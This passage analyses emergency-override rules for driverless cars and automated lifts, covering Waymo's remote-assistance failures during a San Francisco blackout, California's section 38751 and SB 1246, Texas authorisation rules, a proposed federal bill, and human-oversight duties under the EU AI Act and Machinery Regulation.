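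The new ranking of urgent problems should help responders. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity, how many remote staff it has for the cars in operation, or how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Its representatives also discussed paying workers from firms such as the delivery company DoorDash to help stalled cars. This could put more people on the street quickly, but they would face the same traffic as everyone else.

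None of these changes helps a car that can't reach anyone. It needs a fallback rule, such as pulling over to the kerb if it gets no answer within a minute. This rule works even if every phone mast has lost power, and a car parked at the kerb is much less of an obstacle than one stopped in the middle of a junction.

SFCTA's account of the hearing lists Waymo's changes but gives no test results for them. Waymo (2024) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing firm, had confirmed on a closed course that the company's cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle accident scenes. That was a year before the blackout, and a test of how one car behaves can't show how 70 people cope with hundreds of cars at once.

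Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Much of this would be cheap, because a drill for Waymo's remote assistants needs no cars. The company could send them 1,600 simulated requests in an hour while real dispatchers called the hotline and timed the wait for an answer.

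## What the law requires

Since 1 July 2026, California law has required companies that run driverless cars in the state to answer emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds. If Waymo held the kind of drill that Koopman proposes, that limit would be the pass mark.

Laws can provide for an emergency override in several ways. A law may require a specific device, such as the lobby key switch in the American lift code. It may require a result, such as an answered call, and let the company decide how to achieve it. Or it may require human oversight in general terms, as the European Union does for artificial intelligence.

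When the law prescribes a device, an inspector can check it in a minute by turning the key, and a responder knows what to look for. But this fixes the design, which is a bigger problem for cars than for lifts because cars are changing faster. Prescribing a result leaves the design open, although the regulator may not discover that a company has failed until there is an emergency. A general duty of oversight can cover machines that nobody has built yet, but it gives a firefighter no idea what control to expect.

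### California's rules since July 2026

Section 38751 of the California Vehicle Code mostly prescribes results. It applies to companies whose vehicles operate with no human operator on board. SB 1246, a newer law that amends the section, reprints the version now in force. A company must:

- run a free hotline for responders whenever its cars are on public roads, and answer each call within 30 seconds;
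- fit each car with a two-way voice link that reaches a remote employee within 30 seconds;
- give police and firefighters access to any override in the car that lets someone at the scene move it, and train them to use it;
- direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message.

The employee who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. A call handler without access to the cars would therefore not meet this requirement.

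The rule on in-car overrides mentions police and firefighters but not paramedics. An ambulance crew blocked by a driverless car, as in Austin, can call the hotline, but this rule doesn't give them the right to use the car's controls.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, not to their departure, so a car stuck in traffic could stay in the area for half an hour without the company breaking the rule. Officials may identify the place by address, junction or coordinates, so a company can't insist on the longitude and latitude that Tesla requests in its plan.

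Section 38751 does not specify how a company should check who sent a geofencing message. When an official gives notice that they want to send such messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. That would be a good time to agree on a password, because calling back through an agency's switchboard could use up the two minutes.

The section sets no fines. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may not renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on the hotline, voice link and override. The certificate doesn't have to cover geofencing. Trucks of at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) are exempt from the voice-link, override and certification rules, but not from the hotline and geofencing rules.

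The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) explains that under the 2018 regulations the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Since April 2026 it has also been able to reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area. The DMV is more likely to use a penalty that doesn't take every car off the road.

### What SB 1246 will change

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its new duties begin on 1 July 2028. Some online summaries still describe earlier, much stricter versions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses the March version, and the Assembly committee's analysis covers the May version.

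| | March version | May version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | An emergency steering wheel in every driverless commercial vehicle | A control in every such vehicle to disable it, put it in neutral or turn it off | Remote staff may provide the override if the vehicle has no manual controls |
| Remote staff | At least one for every three passenger vehicles | At least one for every five | No ratio, but enough staff to respond immediately |
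| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Within a maximum time set by the DMV | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on response times |
| Who must be in the United States | Remote drivers, remote assistants and technicians | The same | Remote drivers only |

For a commercial vehicle without manual controls, such as a Zoox robotaxi, remote staff must be able to move it as a responder directs, turn it off and keep it still, or put it in neutral so that responders can move it. If none of these gets the vehicle out of the way, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow truck.

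A crew could push a Zoox car clear if it were in neutral. However, the list of abilities ends in "or", so a company might argue that it needs to provide only one of them. If it provided only a way to turn the car off, the car would still block the street.

An emergency steering wheel would not depend on a phone connection or an available employee if a responder could unlock it without calling the company.

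#### Staffing and phone failures

From 2028, companies must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for support. They must also secure enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in their own planning. This leaves companies some freedom to plan for an ordinary busy day rather than a citywide power cut.

The staffing rule excuses a slow response if a wider failure of the phone network has cut off the car. If a blackout like San Francisco's stopped cars again, a lost connection could therefore excuse a slow response, but a backlog of the kind that Waymo blamed would probably breach the rule.

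If a shared fault is likely to immobilise a substantial number of cars in one area, the company must immediately give local dispatchers the cars' locations. The June version covered any event that could affect "multiple" vehicles. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) warned that this could overload responders with notices about minor incidents, and the final wording is narrower.

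The same committee questioned a rule requiring outside firms that provide technicians to employ at least 50, because a small towing company nearby might arrive sooner. The enacted law keeps the rule but adds an alternative for towing firms that already work with public agencies.

#### Penalties and records

A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 each time a company breaks the rules on sending technicians or reporting fleetwide failures. It can also seek up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after a responder requests a technician. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco would have qualified only if a responder had requested one within the first ten minutes, and the blockage in Austin would have been much too short.

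Breaking these rules is not a crime. NHTSA pointed out in its July 2026 letter that human drivers who impede responders face fines and even jail. Jailing someone would make little sense when a car's software is at fault, but a $10,000 penalty is small for a company with thousands of cars, so the DMV's power to restrict a fleet is probably the stronger deterrent.

Companies will also have to give the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times and of their responses to emergencies and obstructions. The department will publish a summary for each manufacturer. These summaries should show how quickly companies deal with problems, but not how often their cars behave correctly at emergencies, so fire chiefs still won't have a failure rate.

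### The dispute over SB 1246

The California Professional Firefighters supported SB 1246 because dealing with a driverless car takes crews away from rescue work. In a statement quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, they cited more than 70 reports of interference at fire and medical scenes in San Francisco in 2023. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, describes a car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it.

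These cases are good evidence that crews need a fast way to move a car, but weaker evidence for any particular device, because a prompt answer from the company might also have solved the problem near Redwood City.

#### Where remote staff should work

SEIU California, the service workers' union that sponsored the bill, argued that the San Francisco blackout had shown existing rules to be inadequate. It also wanted remote assistants to work in the United States, arguing that driverless cars are replacing American drivers. The Legislature's reason, given in its findings, was that distance delays communication with the car.

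Manila is about 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, so a signal in a fibre-optic cable takes at least 0.11 seconds to travel there and back. A car moving at 40 km/h covers 1.2 metres in that time. This delay matters for remote driving but hardly for advice, so the enacted law seems right to require only remote drivers to be in the United States, which lets Waymo keep its assistants in the Philippines.

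#### How many staff are enough

For a fleet of 3,000 cars, the March version would have required 1,000 remote staff on duty and the May version 600. In the earlier example, based on the blackout that prompted these ratios, 107 assistants were enough to prevent a queue.

Research by Bogg and Birrell, which the Assembly committee used to assess the ratio, is also evidence against the March version. They found that people supervising only three vehicles tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and hand over control unnecessarily.

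*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, made a better objection to the ratio. It said that staffing should depend on how the system performs, measured, for example, by how many requests for help the cars send per hour, trip or mile. A company that halved its requests would then need fewer people, whereas a fixed ratio would still require the same number. The weakness is that companies keep those figures private.

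The foundation also objected that the ten-minute limit for technicians ignored geography and traffic. A coalition of companies and business groups agreed, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes its claim that exits 50 and 78 on one California highway are more than 60 miles apart. California numbers its exits by mile, so the distance is probably about 28 miles, but even that takes more than 20 minutes to drive.

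A rule that sets an arrival time still specifies a result rather than a device. The problem was that the same time applied in both central San Francisco and the desert. The DMV's guidelines must account for location, traffic and the type of incident, which is more sensible, though a city can't sue a company merely for missing a guideline.

#### Whether to wait, and who should decide

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association asked legislators to let section 38751 and the DMV's new regulations take effect before adding more rules. Companies got most of the delay this argument could justify, because the new duties start two years after section 38751 took effect. That gives the state time to see whether the 30-second hotline works.

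Reason also argued that vehicle design is a matter for federal regulators. Federal law generally prevents states from setting vehicle safety standards that are inconsistent with federal ones, a principle called pre-emption. The May version would have required the state highway patrol to review the design of overrides, so the Assembly committee thought pre-emption might make parts of it invalid.

The Senate Judiciary Committee had been less concerned in April about the SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill that would allow some cars without manual controls and displace state and local laws on driverless cars. It considered the bill's passage speculative and concluded that pre-emption was not yet an issue.

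The final version of SB 1246 probably reduces the risk of a successful challenge, because it mostly regulates how a company runs its service. But staff can't put a car in neutral remotely unless the manufacturer has built the car to allow it, so a company could still argue that California is regulating the vehicle's design.

### Texas

Texas requires less. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed a state authorisation to carry passengers or goods in vehicles without a human driver. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* states that applicants must certify that they have given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for how responders should interact with the vehicle. The authorisation is free and does not expire.

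The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 such plans from 16 companies. Publishing them helps responders prepare, but an officer who arrives at a stalled truck is unlikely to have read the plan for that truck.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict an authorisation only if a vehicle's operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The definition of serious bodily injury includes a substantial risk of death, so blocking the only ambulance to a cardiac arrest might qualify. The brief blockage in Austin probably would not. Police can still enforce traffic laws against the vehicle.

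If the company appeals to the state's hearings office, a hearing must take place within 60 days of the department's request for one. Otherwise, the company automatically regains its authorisation. This protects companies from a long suspension without a hearing, but a backlog at the hearings office could put an unsafe fleet back on the road.

### The federal bill and guidance

Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, introduced the *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in late July 2026. The bill would require each company to submit a detailed guide for emergency agencies and a short rescue sheet for responders at the scene. Both would follow a standard format, and the Department of Transportation would publish them on a searchable website.

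The bill's hotline would have the same 30-second limit as California's, but its geofencing rule would be stricter. The two minutes would start when an official issued the notice, not when the company received it, and the company would have to comply within that time instead of just instructing its cars. Cars could still drive out of the area. A notice could last up to 72 hours, and an official could renew it.

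The bill would let any federal, state, tribal or local agency send a geofence notice. This avoids delay when an unfamiliar agency is in charge, but it gives impostors many more agencies to impersonate. The bill leaves the procedure for sending notices to a later federal rule, which could require proof of identity.

If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the hotline rule would begin that April and the geofencing rule by the end of June. The department would have until January 2029 to set a minimum standard for how responders communicate with, move and disable driverless cars. Companies would then have a year to comply, and cars already on the road could get another year, so a common procedure might not apply to every car until 2031.

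The bill is unlikely to move that fast. In its *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, doubts that Congress will act on driverless cars in the current session. It notes that members facing midterm elections may see little benefit in voting on a contentious issue, and that neither party has a definite strategy on jobs or pre-emption.

Federal regulators are making it easier to sell cars without manual controls. Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that Zoox received permission in July to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws.

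NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new approach to such permissions, in which the agency can change a company's operating conditions as its technology develops. NHTSA could in principle use those conditions to require a responder control without waiting for a rule covering every manufacturer.

According to Fischer, NHTSA is updating its general guidance on driverless cars for the first time since 2017 and has asked for comments on remote assistance and on how the cars interact with emergency responders. Guidance can help companies agree on a procedure, but they don't have to follow it.

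### Europe's general duty of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. The Act does not specify a key, a hotline or a response time.

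This is more like an emergency stop than direct command, and a lift near a fire may have no safe state to stop in.

#### When a learned component is high-risk

A learned component in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component under one of the product laws listed in the Act and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. An AI system that is itself such a product can also be high-risk. The listed laws cover lifts, which need independent assessment, so whether a learned component in a lift is high-risk depends mainly on whether it affects safety.

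A dispatcher that only assigns calls, like the one in Amsterdam, would probably not be high-risk if recall bypasses it. It would become a safety component if an installer also used it to carry out recall. The engineers' choice of where to connect the override therefore affects their legal duties as well as the lift's reliability.

The EU delayed these duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed uses, such as running critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products such as lifts.

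The May 2026 political agreement behind this law also narrowed the Act's scope. AI that only assists users or improves performance would not automatically count as high-risk if its failure created no danger. The Act would no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission would instead add the AI requirements to machinery law.

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A component that keeps learning in service clearly fits this description, but it is less clear whether a model that is fixed after training does. Machines with such behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

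The regulation is more specific about autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts. It allows a remote supervisor to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. Most machines must also have an emergency stop, so a firefighter could stop a forklift but might have to find its supervisor to have it moved out of a doorway.

Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. However, the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI.

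#### Whether oversight includes a firefighter

Article 14 is mainly about the organisation using the AI system, which the Act calls the deployer. The manufacturer provides the means of oversight, and the deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system. In an office tower, those people might be the building manager's staff. A firefighter who arrives during an emergency has legal authority over the scene, but the building manager hasn't assigned them to oversee the system.

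Article 14 can arguably be read more broadly. It aims to prevent risks to health and safety during intended use and foreseeable misuse, and a lift designer can foresee a fire. A manufacturer could therefore decide that effective oversight requires a firefighters' switch, and the building's owner could arrange for the fire service to use it. But this reading depends on the manufacturer and owner thinking of responders, and Article 14 gives a fire chief no clear right to demand a control from either.

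The older law on lifts gives responders a firmer basis for taking control. The EU's Lifts Directive requires lifts that may be used during a fire to have controls that let rescue teams take priority. This applies whether the controller follows fixed rules or uses machine learning, and it covers firefighters even if the owner hasn't chosen them to oversee the system.
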